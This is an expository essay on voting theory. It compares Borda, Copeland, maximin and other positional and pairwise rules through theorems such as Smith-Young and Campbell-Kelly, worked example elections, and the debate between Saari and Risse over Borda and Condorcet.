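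In an electorate where every possible ranking occurs exactly once, all margins are zero and all candidates tie. Now suppose x and y trade places on two ballots, one with x in place *k* and y directly below, and another with y in place *j* and x directly below. All margins are still zero, because x drops below y on one ballot and rises above y on the other. But x gains more points from moving up to place *j* than it loses from moving down from place *k*, so x becomes the sole winner with the margins unchanged.

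Zwicker rejects the idea that C3 rules use the most information, which the numbering of the classes suggests, because it would mean that Borda needs less information than plurality. With five candidates, finding the plurality winner takes only five numbers, the totals of first places, but they cannot be computed from the ten pairwise margins. The classes show whether a particular summary of the votes is enough for a rule, and a different summary would sort the rules differently.

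*On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (2021) uses two summaries side by side. A rule is rank-based if it depends only on how many voters put each candidate in each place, and support-based if it depends only on the numbers N(x, y). Plurality is rank-based but not support-based, and Borda is both. Copeland and maximin are support-based but not rank-based, as two elections with five voters show:

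- Two voters rank abc, and one each rank bca, cab and bac.
- Two voters rank bac, and one each rank acb, cba and abc.

In both elections, a and b each have two first places, two second places and one last place. But a beats both rivals by 3 to 2 in the first election, and b does so in the second. Copeland and maximin therefore elect a in the first and b in the second, while any rank-based rule gives the same result in both.

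When ballots may contain ties, the margins no longer determine the supports, so C2 divides into rules that need only the margins and rules that need the supports themselves. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) places the winning-votes version of maximin in the second group.

### How often the rules tie

With *m* candidates and no tied contests, a Copeland score is a whole number from 0 to *m* − 1, however many people vote, so two candidates can easily have the same score.

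With three or four candidates and no tied contests, Copeland produces a sole winner only if there is a Condorcet winner. Four candidates play six contests, so their scores add up to 6. If no candidate wins all three of their contests, the possible scores are 2, 2, 2, 0 or 2, 2, 1, 1, and at least two candidates share the top score. With five candidates, Copeland can produce a sole winner without a Condorcet winner, as in the 36-voter election, where the scores are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1.

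A Copeland tie can also be hard to break. Zwicker gives an example with 304 voters, of whom 102 rank abc, 101 bca, 100 cab and one cba. Candidate a beats b by 100 votes, b beats c by 102, and c beats a by 100, so all three tie under Copeland. One voter can change a margin by at most 2, so at least 50 voters would have to change their ballots to alter any candidate's Copeland score. Under maximin, a and b tie, each with a worst margin of −100. If one bca voter moved a above c, a would become the sole maximin winner.

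Copeland often ties in simulated elections without a Condorcet winner. In Darlington's simulations of such elections, it tied in every trial with three or four candidates, in 8,656 of 10,000 trials with five, and in 5,041 of 10,000 with ten. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) tested how well voting rules predict the Condorcet winner of a later election. Maximin tied in 2 of 100,000 trials and Copeland in 97,619. These rates are a poor guide to how often Copeland ties in everyday elections, since it never ties when there is a Condorcet winner.

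*How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) calculates how often ties occur when each voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Under maximin, the probability of a tie shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of voters, so an electorate four times as large is about half as likely to tie. Under Copeland, the probability does not shrink towards zero as the electorate grows. Holliday and Pacuit's simulations in *Split Cycle* (2020) gave consistent results, and also showed that the share of elections tied under Copeland hardly changes with the number of candidates.

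Voters who rank at random produce far more cycles than real ones do. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, notes that Condorcet winners are extremely frequent in real-world datasets, and there the comparison can come out the other way. Xia also counted ties in 307 profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data:

| Rule | Profiles with a tie |
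|---|---|
| Borda | 1.6% |
| Copeland-1/2 | 2.6% |
| Plurality | 4.6% |
| Maximin | 6.8% |
| Veto | 31.3% |

Most of the ties under veto come from profiles with more candidates than voters, where several candidates must have no last-place votes. Small electorates may also explain why maximin ties more often than Copeland here, because pairwise contests are more often tied when there are few voters. Suppose x ties with y and beats everyone else, while y ties with both x and z and beats the rest. Both x and y have a worst margin of zero, so they tie under maximin. Copeland-1/2 elects x, who has one more win.

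## The case for adding up points, and for Borda among the scoring rules

Suppose two branches of an association vote separately on the same candidates, and both elect b. It would be odd if counting all the ballots together produced a different winner. Reinforcement excludes this by requiring that if two separate electorates have winners in common, exactly those candidates win when the electorates merge.

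Every positional scoring rule satisfies reinforcement, because a candidate's score in the merged electorate is the sum of its scores in the two parts. If x has the top score in both parts, no rival can have a higher total. A rival can equal x's total only by tying with x in both parts.

Maximin violates reinforcement. Suppose the branches have ten and five voters:

- **Branch 1:** three abc, four bca, three cab
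- **Branch 2:** three bac, two abc

In the first branch, a beats b by 6 to 4, b beats c by 7 to 3, and c beats a by 7 to 3. Maximin elects b, whose worst defeat is the smallest. It also elects b in the second branch, where b beats both rivals. But in the merged electorate, a beats both b and c by 8 to 7, so maximin elects a, whom neither branch chose. Borda elects b in both branches and in the merged electorate.

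### The Smith-Young theorem

Reinforcement comes close to characterizing the scoring rules. Smith in 1973 and Young in 1975 proved that the anonymous, neutral rules that satisfy it are exactly the compound scoring rules. A compound rule finds the winners with one score vector, and may break ties with a second, remaining ties with a third, and so on. Smith's result covers rules that rank all the candidates and Young's covers rules that choose winners, according to *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 1997).

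One more condition, continuity, leaves only rules with a single vector. It requires that if x is the sole winner in one electorate, enough copies of that electorate can outweigh any other fixed group of voters. Borda with plurality as the tie-breaker is a compound rule that violates continuity. Four voters with the ballots abc, cba, acb and bca give every candidate four Borda points, and a wins the tie-break with two first places. If a voter with the ballot bac joins them, b leads a by one Borda point, however many copies of the four ballots are added.

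The difference disappears if the number of voters has an upper limit. Adding a small enough bonus for first place to the Borda vector then breaks ties without overturning a Borda lead. Zwicker notes in the handbook of Brandt and colleagues that every compound rule is equivalent to a simple scoring rule under such a limit.

The theorem allows some undesirable scoring rules, such as electing the candidate with the lowest Borda score. Monotonicity excludes any vector that gives a place more points than the place above it. This is because all candidates tie when every ranking occurs once, and a candidate who then moved up into the place worth fewer points would lose points and no longer be among the winners. The Pareto property excludes the remaining undesirable rule, under which all candidates always tie.

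The proof of the theorem is geometric. An anonymous rule depends only on how many voters have each ranking, so a profile is a point with one coordinate per ranking. If every ranking occurs equally often, anonymity and neutrality make all candidates tie. By reinforcement, adding such a balanced electorate never changes a result. Points with negative coordinates can therefore also represent elections, because adding enough balanced voters makes every count positive.

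Reinforcement also implies that if x wins at two points, x wins at their sum, and that copying an electorate never changes its winners. The points at which x wins therefore form a convex region. Unless every candidate always ties, the regions for x and y meet only along a flat boundary, so a weighted sum of the ballot counts decides between them. By neutrality, a ballot's weight depends only on the places of x and y on it. Comparing three candidates at a time then shows that the weight is a number for x's place minus a number for y's place, and these numbers form the score vector. If the rule breaks ties on the boundary, the same argument within the boundary gives the next score vector.

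The case for adding up points also applies when ballots aren't rankings. Chebotarev and Shamis list a theorem by Roger Myerson that covers any kind of ballot. Under the theorem, a rule that satisfies reinforcement, anonymity, continuity and a weakened form of neutrality must assign points to the candidates on each ballot and add them up.

### The conflict with Condorcet's principle

No Condorcet-consistent rule for three or more candidates satisfies reinforcement. Zwicker proves this with nine voters in two groups:

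- **Six voters:** two abc, two cab, two bca
- **Three voters:** two bac, one abc

Suppose a Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies reinforcement. It must elect someone in the group of six, where the majorities form a cycle, so say b is among the winners. In the group of three, b beats a by 2 to 1 and c by 3 to 0, so b is the Condorcet winner and wins alone. Reinforcement then requires b to be the sole winner among all nine voters. But a beats both b and c by 5 to 4 among the nine, so the rule must elect a alone, which is a contradiction.

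If a is among the winners in the group of six, two acb ballots and one cab ballot lead to the same contradiction, with c as the Condorcet winner of the merged group. If c is among them, two cba ballots and one bca ballot lead to it, with b as the Condorcet winner. If the rule satisfies the Pareto property, the proof extends to more than three candidates by placing the extra candidates at the bottom of every ballot. Zwicker notes that the theorem also holds without the Pareto property, but the proof is harder.

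Under any positional scoring rule, the group of six voters gives every candidate the same score, because each candidate stands in each place twice. The other three voters therefore decide the result. Among them, b scores s1 − s2 more points than a. This difference is never negative, so no positional scoring rule makes a, the Condorcet winner, the sole winner.

A defender of pairwise majorities can reply that the two groups agree less than they seem to. In the group of six, b is among the winners although voters prefer a to b by 4 to 2. In the group of three, b leads a by only 2 to 1, so the merged electorate prefers a by 5 to 4. The association's two branches are similar, since the first elected b under maximin although six of its ten members preferred a. Reinforcement compares only the lists of winners, which don't show how strongly a group objects to them.

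The conflict also depends on asking for a winner instead of a ranking. Kemeny's rule returns the rankings with the fewest pairwise disagreements, summed over all voters, and always puts a Condorcet winner first. Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, note that it satisfies reinforcement for whole rankings but not for the top place. In the nine-voter example, Kemeny's rule returns abc, bca and cab for the group of six and bac for the group of three. The groups share a winner, b, but no ranking, so the merged result, abc, violates reinforcement for winners but not for rankings. A committee choosing one person still has to choose between reinforcement and Condorcet consistency.

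### Borda's objection to plurality

Plurality and veto also satisfy reinforcement, so it does not favor one score vector over another. The argument for Borda's equal steps begins with his objection to plurality. In the translation in de Grazia's *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System* (1953), Borda grants that the candidate with the most votes is the right choice when there are only two candidates, but says that assuming this can lead to error in all other cases.

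Borda's example has 21 voters. Eight rank the candidates ABC, seven BCA and six CBA. Plurality elects A with eight first places, although A loses to both B and C by 13 to 8 in head-to-head votes. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a weaker third. If first, second and third places earn 2, 1 and 0 points, A has 16 points, B has 28 and C has 19. B wins, and also beats C head to head by 15 to 6. Barnett reports in *The French Connection* that Borda called this method "election by order of merit".

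The Borda rule can never elect a Condorcet loser. A candidate's Borda score increases with the sum of its margins, as the previous section showed. A Condorcet loser has only negative margins, so their sum is negative. The sums for all candidates add up to zero, because the two candidates in each contest have opposite margins. Some other candidate must therefore have a positive sum and a higher Borda score. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner always scores above the average, though not always highest. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) repeats the mathematician Donald Saari's observation that Borda is the only positional rule that always ranks a Condorcet winner above a Condorcet loser.

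Fishburn and Gehrlein proved in 1976 that every scoring rule except Borda elects a Condorcet loser in some election. With three candidates, two constructions are enough to prove this. Let s2 again be the score for second place, with 1 point for first and 0 for last.

If s2 is above 1/2, the rule gives too many points to middling candidates. Take *L* voters with the ballot yxz, *L* with zxy and one with yzx. Candidate x loses to both rivals by one vote, but has 2*L*·s2 points against *L* + 1 for y and fewer for z, so x wins once *L* is large enough. If s2 is below 1/2, the rule gives too many points to divisive candidates. Take *L* voters for each of the ballots xyz, xzy, yzx and zyx, plus one extra yzx voter. Candidate x still loses both contests by one vote, but has 2*L* points against *L* + 2*L*·s2 + 1 for y and fewer for z, so x again wins once *L* is large enough.

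Smith's result that Borda is the only scoring rule under which a Condorcet winner never finishes last is equivalent to Borda being the only scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser. Reversing every ballot turns a Condorcet loser into a Condorcet winner. Reversing and negating the score vector as well changes the sign of every candidate's score, so the candidate who was first is now last. A scoring rule that elects a Condorcet loser therefore has a counterpart that puts a Condorcet winner last. Boehmer and colleagues use this operation, which turns plurality into veto and leaves Borda unchanged apart from a constant.

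### How close to Borda is close enough?

Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes calculated how often scoring rules elect a Condorcet loser when there is one. Doi and Nakamura report their figures for three candidates and 101 voters:

| Score for second place | Probability of electing the Condorcet loser |
|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 0.047 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 0.013 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 0 |
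| 0.6 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 |
| 1 (veto) | 0.045 |

These probabilities depend on how we assume voters form their rankings, but the pattern is clear, and a rule can avoid most of these failures without being exactly Borda. At 0.3, the value for the first three Formula One scores, the probability is about a ninth of plurality's.

Doi and Nakamura then asked whether a rule closer to Borda is better in every profile. They say that one scoring rule dominates another if it elects a Condorcet loser only in profiles where the other does too, and in fewer of them. Borda dominates every other scoring rule because it never elects a Condorcet loser. They proved that no other scoring rule dominates another, for any number of candidates. Even a rule with s2 = 0.499 elects a Condorcet loser in some profiles where plurality does not.

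An election with 2,211 voters shows how this can happen. The ballots are 1,102 xzy, 1,100 yzx, and three each of yxz, zxy and zyx. Candidate x loses to both y and z by 1,106 to 1,105.

| Score for second place | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 1,102 | 1,103 | 6 | y |
| 0.499 | 1,104.994 | 1,104.497 | 1,104.798 | x |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 1,105 | 1,104.5 | 1,107 | z |

Plurality avoids electing x here only because the third candidate, y, has one more first place than x. Borda elects z, the Condorcet winner. The theorem therefore sets Borda apart from all other scoring rules, but it is weak evidence against near-Borda rules in practice, because dominance requires a better or equal result in every profile and an election as finely balanced as this one would be rare.

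### A compromise candidate and a recursive version

Borda handles Condorcet winners less well than Condorcet losers. If three voters rank abc and two rank bca, a is the first choice of a majority, but Borda elects b by 7 points to 6. Some defenders accept this result because every voter ranks b first or second, while two of the five rank a last. They see Borda as a compromise that gives weight to a minority even when the majority agrees completely.

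That defence treats the number of candidates between two others on a ballot as meaningful. Dummett regarded this number as a rough measure of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other, and less rough when there are more options. Farkas and Nitzan derived the Borda rule without strength of preference, from closeness to unanimity. Moving a candidate from place *k* to the top of a ballot takes *k* − 1 swaps with the next candidate up, one for each Borda point the candidate is missing on that ballot. In the 36-voter election, making b everyone's first choice takes 144 − 75 = 69 swaps, while d needs 71 and a needs 72.

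Someone who wants both Borda scores and Condorcet consistency can apply Borda repeatedly. Nanson's rule drops every candidate with a below-average Borda score, recalculates the scores for the rest and repeats. It never drops a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner's score is above average in every round. In the 36-voter election the average is 72, so c and e drop out with 70 points each. Among a, b and d the sums of margins are −2, 0 and 2, so a drops out next, and d then beats b by 20 to 16. Maximin also elects d, but Borda doesn't.

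*Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) credits Smith with showing that Borda is the only score that guarantees Condorcet consistency in such elimination procedures. The University of Melbourne has used recursive Borda rules. Marquette, Michigan, also used them, but repealed its ordinance in 1933 because the count was so complex. Nanson's rule violates reinforcement, as does every other Condorcet-consistent rule.

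### Young's axioms

In 1974 Young characterized Borda with neutrality, reinforcement and two further conditions:

- **Faithfulness:** if there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins.
- **Cancellation:** if every head-to-head contest is a tie, all candidates tie.

Young's conditions do not include anonymity because it follows from cancellation and reinforcement. Let P and Q be profiles with the same margins, and let R be Q with every ballot reversed. All margins in Q + R are zero, so all candidates tie by cancellation, and by reinforcement adding Q + R to P does not change P's winners. All margins in P + R are also zero, so adding P + R to Q does not change Q's winners. Both additions produce P + Q + R, so P and Q must have the same winners. The winners therefore depend only on the margins, which do not change when two voters swap ballots.

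By the Smith-Young theorem, the rule must be a compound scoring rule, and Borda is the only positional scoring rule that depends on margins alone. Using a different scoring vector to break Borda ties would violate cancellation, because it would favor some candidate in an electorate where every margin is zero. Faithfulness then rules out both the rule that elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score and the rule that always declares a tie.

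Copeland and maximin satisfy all four conditions except reinforcement, and plurality satisfies all except cancellation. Reinforcement separates Borda from the pairwise rules, and cancellation separates it from the other scoring rules. Someone could reject cancellation too. If one voter ranks abc and another cba, a and c are each one voter's last choice, which might count in favor of b. Veto elects b from these two ballots, plurality gives a tie between a and c, and Borda gives a tie among all three.

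Other axioms lead to Borda. Maskin, for instance, derived it from a weakened form of Kenneth Arrow's independence condition, which limits how other candidates can affect the choice between two.

### Splitting a majority into two parts

Saari went further than Young and argued that pairwise majorities themselves are misleading whenever they conflict with Borda. Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, divides every profile with three candidates into four components:

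- The kernel contains equal numbers of all six rankings, and everyone ties.
- The basic component gives the same ranking under every positional rule and every pairwise vote.
- The reversal component creates differences between positional rules but does not affect pairwise majorities.
- The cyclic component changes pairwise margins but does not affect any positional rule.

Borda is the only positional rule whose result depends solely on the basic component. According to Saari, the other components cause all the differences between the results of voting rules when there are three candidates.

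One of Saari's examples has 114 voters: 33 rank ABC, 25 CAB, 17 CBA, 14 BCA and 25 BAC. A is the Condorcet winner, beating both B and C by 58 to 56. B wins under Borda, and C wins under plurality with 42 first places. A gets 33 + 50·s2 points and B gets 39 + 50·s2, so B always finishes six points ahead of A, and no positional scoring rule elects A.

Suppose we now remove 30 voters, ten each with the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB. Together, they put every candidate in every place equally often. Without them, B beats A by 46 to 38 and C by 52 to 32, so B replaces A as the Condorcet winner. A's narrow majorities depended on these 30 voters. This is the most persuasive form of Saari's case, because it doesn't rely on points. A supporter of Condorcet has to explain why 30 such evenly arranged ballots should decide the election.

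The same separation works for margins with any number of candidates. Let B(x) be the sum of x's margins. Then

margin of x over y = (B(x) − B(y))/*m* + cyclic part

The first term is the Borda part. It contains the same information as the Borda scores, since adding up x's Borda parts against all opponents gives B(x). The cyclic parts for each candidate add up to zero, so x's gains from them in some contests cancel its losses in others. Zwicker points out that the same mathematics underlies Kirchhoff's laws for electric circuits, with current in place of votes.

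In the 36-voter election, b beats c by 10, and their margins sum to 6 and −4. The Borda part of b's win is therefore (6 − (−4))/5 = 2, and the cyclic part is the remaining 8. The ten contests split as follows:

| Contest | Margin | Borda part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| b over c | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| b over a | 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| a over e | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| d over b | 4 | −0.8 | 4.8 |
| e over b | 4 | −2 | 6 |
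| d over e | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| c over e | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| a over d | 2 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| c over a | 2 | −0.8 | 2.8 |
| c over d | 2 | −1.2 | 3.2 |

The Borda parts alone give a consistent ranking, with b first, then d, then a, and c and e last. They also add up along any path, so the parts for b over d (0.8) and d over c (1.2) sum to the part for b over c (2). The cyclic parts are much larger and reverse five of the ten contests. The Copeland winner c has three wins, and the Borda part does not favor c in any of them, so deleting the cyclic parts would remove all three. It would also remove most of what the voters said about pairs, since the cyclic parts account for 92 percent of the sum of the squared margins.

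### The dispute between Saari and Risse

The first of Saari's two reasons for discarding cycles is symmetry. A voter who ranks abc and a voter who ranks cba disagree about every pair of candidates, so they should cancel out, just as 40 supporters of one candidate cancel out 40 supporters of the other in a two-way race. Saari argues that the ballots abc, bca and cab should also cancel out, because together they put each candidate in each place once.

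The other reason is that pairwise totals don't show whether each voter's preferences are consistent. Those three ballots, the ones in Condorcet's paradox, produce a 2 to 1 majority in each contest. A voter with abc, a voter with cba and a third who prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a would produce the same totals. Three anonymous voters can produce these totals in five ways, four of which include at least one voter with cyclic preferences. Saari's figure of 80 percent comes from this count. Saari concludes that a pairwise count treats voters with consistent rankings as if they were irrational, and that the Condorcet winner is therefore suspect.

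The philosopher Mathias Risse rejects both reasons. In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005), Risse argues against Saari's claim that Borda is the only reasonable rule and defends Kemeny's majoritarian rule instead. These objections matter equally for Copeland and maximin, which also respond to cycles.

Risse answers the argument about irrational voters by saying that Borda needs ranked ballots, so a supporter of Condorcet may assume them too, which rules out voters with cyclic preferences. Saari (2006), in *Which is better*, replies that one can calculate Borda scores from pairwise votes without rankings, and that a voter with cyclic preferences then contributes a tie. Saari and Sieberg applied this to engineering decisions in which cyclic data do occur. Chebotarev and Shamis list Nitzan and Rubinstein's characterization of this extended Borda rule, which allows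 voters to have inconsistent pairwise preferences.

Saari is right that Borda extends to such voters, which answers Risse's claim that it does not. But this does not show that pairwise counts give the wrong result when every voter submits a ranking. The two electorates with equal totals are different, but any rule that uses only pairwise votes must treat them alike, including Borda, which depends on the same totals. Borda gives a tie in both cases, although by Saari's own reasoning the electorate with the cyclic voter should produce a cycle once the opposite rankings abc and cba cancel out.

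Risse's more fundamental reply to the argument from symmetry is that removing the ballots abc, bca and cab is not neutral between opposing views about a pair, because it takes two votes away from "a over b" and only one from "b over a". Removing abc and cba is neutral. Risse proposes a general condition that permits removing any set of ballots in which each pairwise view and its opposite occur equally often. Borda and Kemeny both satisfy it. To justify removing cycles as well, Saari must assume that the purpose of the vote is to measure each candidate's standing in the rankings, which is already the idea behind Borda.

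An example from Goto and Nakada supports Risse here. Four voters rank bac, four cba and four acb, so all three candidates tie under Borda with 12 points each, but eight of the 12 voters prefer b to a. Six more voters then join them, three with abc, two with bca and one with cab. On their own, these six give a and b seven Borda points each and prefer a to b by 4 to 2. When the two groups are combined, a and b still tie, with 19 points each, but the majority now prefers b to a by 10 to 8. Adding the 12 voters therefore leaves the Borda ranking unchanged but reverses the majority between a and b.

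Saari's symmetry argument also relies on the idea behind reinforcement. Any anonymous and neutral rule declares a tie when the only three ballots are abc, bca and cab. Reinforcement then implies that adding or removing these three ballots together never changes the result. Someone who rejects reinforcement because a tie can hide a cycle will reject Saari's cancellation of cycles for the same reason, so the two arguments do not support Borda independently.

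Saari also objects that one more ballot can abruptly change the ranking under Kemeny's rule, moving a candidate from top to bottom in an election with 17,000 voters. Risse replies that majority decisions can always depend on a single vote, and that a surprising consequence counts against a rule only if it also looks wrong to someone who accepts the reasons for the rule. By that standard, a result that looks wrong to a majoritarian does not necessarily count against Borda's rule either.

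Risse also defended majority decisions against Saari in an earlier reply, *Democracy and Social Choice* (2003), and concludes in both papers that several rules can be reasonable for the same election, even if they elect different people. Borda measures the support for each candidate across the rankings, while Kemeny's rule measures the support for each ranking across the pairwise votes. Saari doubts that "reasonable" means much here, because Risse welcomes an argument from approval voting that could make almost any outcome acceptable, perhaps even a Condorcet loser. In the 36-voter election, for example, sincere approval ballots can elect any of the five candidates. But Risse uses approval voting only as additional support. Risse's main argument is that each side's case against the other starts from its own view of what an election should measure, and Saari's objection to approval voting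 does not answer it.

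## The case for following pairwise majorities

The Condorcet principle requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, whenever there is one. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner but the rule elects y. A majority of voters prefer x to y, so they could pass a motion to replace y with x. If x is elected instead, no motion to replace x with another candidate can win a majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this stability as a main reason for electing the Condorcet winner.

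The argument starts from majority rule between two candidates, which May's theorem supports and Borda accepted. If x would defeat y in a two-way race, someone who elects y has to explain why the presence of a third candidate, who also loses to x, should reverse that result. Borda's rule can even fail to elect a candidate whom a majority ranks first.

Maximin satisfies the principle, as shown earlier, and so does Copeland-alpha. Under Copeland-alpha, a Condorcet winner has *m* − 1 points, one from each contest. Every other candidate loses to the Condorcet winner and so has at most *m* − 2 points, whatever alpha is.

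### A theorem about strategic voting

Electing the Condorcet winner gives voters no reason to misreport their rankings, as long as there is a Condorcet winner both before and after they change their ballots. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and some voters prefer y. They already rank y above x, so no change to their ballots can reduce x's majority over y. Since y still loses to x, y can't become the Condorcet winner. This is true for a single voter and for a group of any size.

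Campbell and Kelly proved the key theorem in 2003. Zwicker's version, in the handbook of Brandt and colleagues, covers profiles that have a Condorcet winner, three or more candidates and an odd number of voters. On these profiles, electing the Condorcet winner is the only anonymous and neutral rule that always returns a single winner and that no voter can manipulate.

To see why, suppose another rule with these properties elects b in some profile where a is the Condorcet winner.

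1. If one voter changes a ballot without moving b below anyone new, b still wins. Suppose z won instead. If the voter originally ranked z above b, the change was a successful manipulation. If not, the voter ranks b above z on both ballots, so a voter who sincerely held the new ranking would gain by casting the old one.
2. Move a and b to the top of every ballot in their existing order, and list everyone else alphabetically below them. By step 1, b still wins. Let *q* be the number of voters who now rank b first, which is less than half of *n* because a beats b.
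3. Let voters who rank a first swap a and b, one at a time, until *n* − *q* voters rank b first. By step 1, b still wins.
4. Exchanging the names a and b in the profile from step 2 gives the same ballots in the same numbers as step 3. By anonymity and neutrality, a must therefore win there, which is a contradiction.

The number of voters must be odd because otherwise a and b would tie partway through step 3, leaving no Condorcet winner. Campbell and Kelly's original theorem uses weaker conditions than anonymity and neutrality, namely that every candidate can win in some profile and that no single voter always decides the result.

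Zwicker suggests that the theorem can plausibly be considered May's theorem for three or more candidates. But in a real election, voters can cast false ballots that create a cycle. The Condorcet principle then gives no answer, and voters may gain from how a particular rule resolves the cycle. The theorem therefore supports the principle but does not show that Copeland or maximin is safe from manipulation.

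### Condorcet's 81 voters

No positional scoring rule is Condorcet-consistent. Condorcet's own example from 1785 has 81 voters: 30 rank ABC, one ACB, 29 BAC, ten BCA, ten CAB and one CBA. A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. The candidates stand in these places:

| Candidate | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 39 | 11 |
| B | 39 | 31 | 11 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 59 |

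The difference between the scores of B and A is

S(B) − S(A) = (39 − 31) × s1 + (31 − 39) × s2 = 8(s1 − s2)

B therefore outscores A whenever first place earns more points than second. Under veto, the two places earn the same, so A and B tie. No scoring rule makes A the sole winner. Adding candidates at the bottom of every ballot doesn't change the calculation, so the proof holds for three or more candidates.

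Brams and Fishburn (2002), in *Voting Procedures*, give a version with only seven voters. Three rank xab, two abx, one axb and one bxa. Candidate x beats each rival by 4 to 3, but a's score exceeds x's by s2 − s3 because both have three first places and a has one fewer last place.

A Condorcet winner can finish much lower than second under scoring rules that give strictly more points for every higher place. In *Paradoxes of voting*, Fishburn (1974) shows that for any number of candidates *m* of three or more, there is an election in which at least *m* − 2 rivals outscore the Condorcet winner under all of these rules. With ten candidates, that is at least eight rivals.

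Condorcet's example also gives an argument for B. B has eight more first places than A and the same number of last places, so B looks at least as good as A to anyone who judges candidates by their places on the ballots. Saari's method of removing balanced groups of ballots also favors B. It removes ten ballots each of ABC, BCA and CAB, and one each of ACB, CBA and BAC. This leaves 20 ABC and 28 BAC ballots, so B wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls Saari's argument the most persuasive one against always electing the Condorcet winner.

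Risse's objection to removing cycles also applies here. Of the 33 voters whom Saari would remove, 21 prefer A to B and 12 prefer B to A. Removing them therefore takes nine more votes from A than from B, in a contest that A wins by one vote.

Points and majorities disagree because of where voters rank C. Of the 41 voters who prefer A to B, 40 rank A directly above B and one puts C between them. Of the 40 who prefer B to A, ten put C between them. Borda counts each of those ten preferences twice, which is enough to put B ahead. If C withdrew, every scoring rule would elect A by 41 to 40. The case for B therefore depends on whether ranking C between B and A shows a stronger preference for B. It might if C is a moderate option between the two. But C loses to A by 60 to 21 and to B by 69 to 12, and a voter may rank C in the middle for reasons unrelated to how far apart A and B are.

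*An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules* (Yonta Mekuko, Moyouwou and colleagues, 2021) expresses the same disagreement without mentioning majorities. Top consistency tests each pair of candidates by moving both to the top of every ballot, without changing their order, and applying the rule to the new ballots. If any candidates are among the winners of every test they take part in, exactly those candidates must win the original election.

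Plurality fails this condition in Condorcet's example. When A and B are moved to the top of every ballot, A has 41 first places and B has 40, and A also wins the test against C. A is the only candidate who passes every test, yet plurality elects B from the original ballots. Yonta Mekuko and colleagues prove that every scoring rule violates top consistency, though their proof doesn't cover elections with exactly three voters.

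They also characterize the Condorcet-consistent rules as a class. Besides top consistency, the characterization requires that when everyone ranks the same two candidates on top, the rule satisfies versions of May's conditions and elects at least one of those two. Their definition of Condorcet consistency is slightly stronger than the usual one. If any candidates lose no head-to-head contest, the rule must elect exactly those candidates, even if they tie some contests. The two definitions coincide when the number of voters is odd and ballots are strict.

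### Copeland and the smallest dominant set

The Condorcet principle does not help to choose between Copeland and maximin, because they differ only when there is no Condorcet winner. One way to extend the principle is to apply it to sets of candidates. A set is dominant if every member beats every candidate outside it. The set of all candidates counts as dominant.

Given any two dominant sets, one contains the other. Otherwise each would have a member the other lacks, and those two candidates would have to beat each other, which is impossible. So there is always a smallest dominant set, called the top cycle or Smith set. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, is its only member.

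Copeland always chooses from this set. Suppose the set has *k* members. Each member beats all *m* − *k* outsiders, so it has at least *m* − *k* points. Each outsider loses to all *k* members and can earn points only against the other outsiders, so it has at most *m* − *k* − 1 points. Every member therefore has more points than every outsider, for any alpha. Copeland also never elects a Condorcet loser, because the other candidates form a dominant set.

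When no contest is tied, a Copeland winner also either beats each rival or beats someone who does. *Choosing from a tournament* examines the set of all candidates with this property, called the uncovered set. In the 36-voter election, c loses to b but beats d, who beats b. A Copeland winner must have this property because if y beat x and everyone x beats, y would have at least one more win than x, so x could not be a Copeland winner.

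Copeland does less well when contests are tied. Brams and Fishburn give an example with the four ballots xyabc, xybac, cbaxy and yacbx. Candidate x beats y by 3 to 1 and ties with a, b and c, so x is the only unbeaten candidate. But y beats each of a, b and c by 3 to 1, so y wins under Copeland-1/2 with 3 points to x's 2.5. Under Copeland-alpha, x has 1 + 3·alpha points and wins alone only if alpha is above 2/3. Maximin elects x. On strict ballots, maximin and Llull's rule (Copeland with alpha equal to 1) always elect exactly the unbeaten candidates if there are any.

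### A Condorcet loser under maximin

Maximin can elect a candidate outside the smallest dominant set. Suppose 30 voters rank four candidates. Ten rank a, b and c in the order abc, ten in the order bca, and ten in the order cab. Of the 30 voters, 14 put d above these three and 16 put d below them. The margins are:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| b | −10 | – | 10 | 2 |
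| c | 10 | −10 | – | 2 |
| d | −2 | −2 | −2 | – |

Candidates a, b and c each have a worst pairwise margin of −10, while d's is −2. Maximin therefore elects d, even though d loses every pairwise contest and 16 of the 30 voters rank d last. Under Copeland, a, b and c tie with two wins each. They also tie under Borda, with 46 points each to d's 42.

Maximin's defenders can point out that d is closest to beating everyone, as Darlington did in the village park example. Three new voters who rank d first would make d the Condorcet winner, while a, b and c would need 11 each. The stability argument also favors d. If d wins, a motion to replace it with a would pass by only 16 to 14, whereas if a wins, a motion to replace it with c would pass by 20 to 10.

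But majorities prefer each of a, b and c to d, and d wins only because voters disagree about which of the three is best. Someone who rejects d but wants to use margins can apply maximin to the smallest dominant set alone, which gives a three-way tie in this example.

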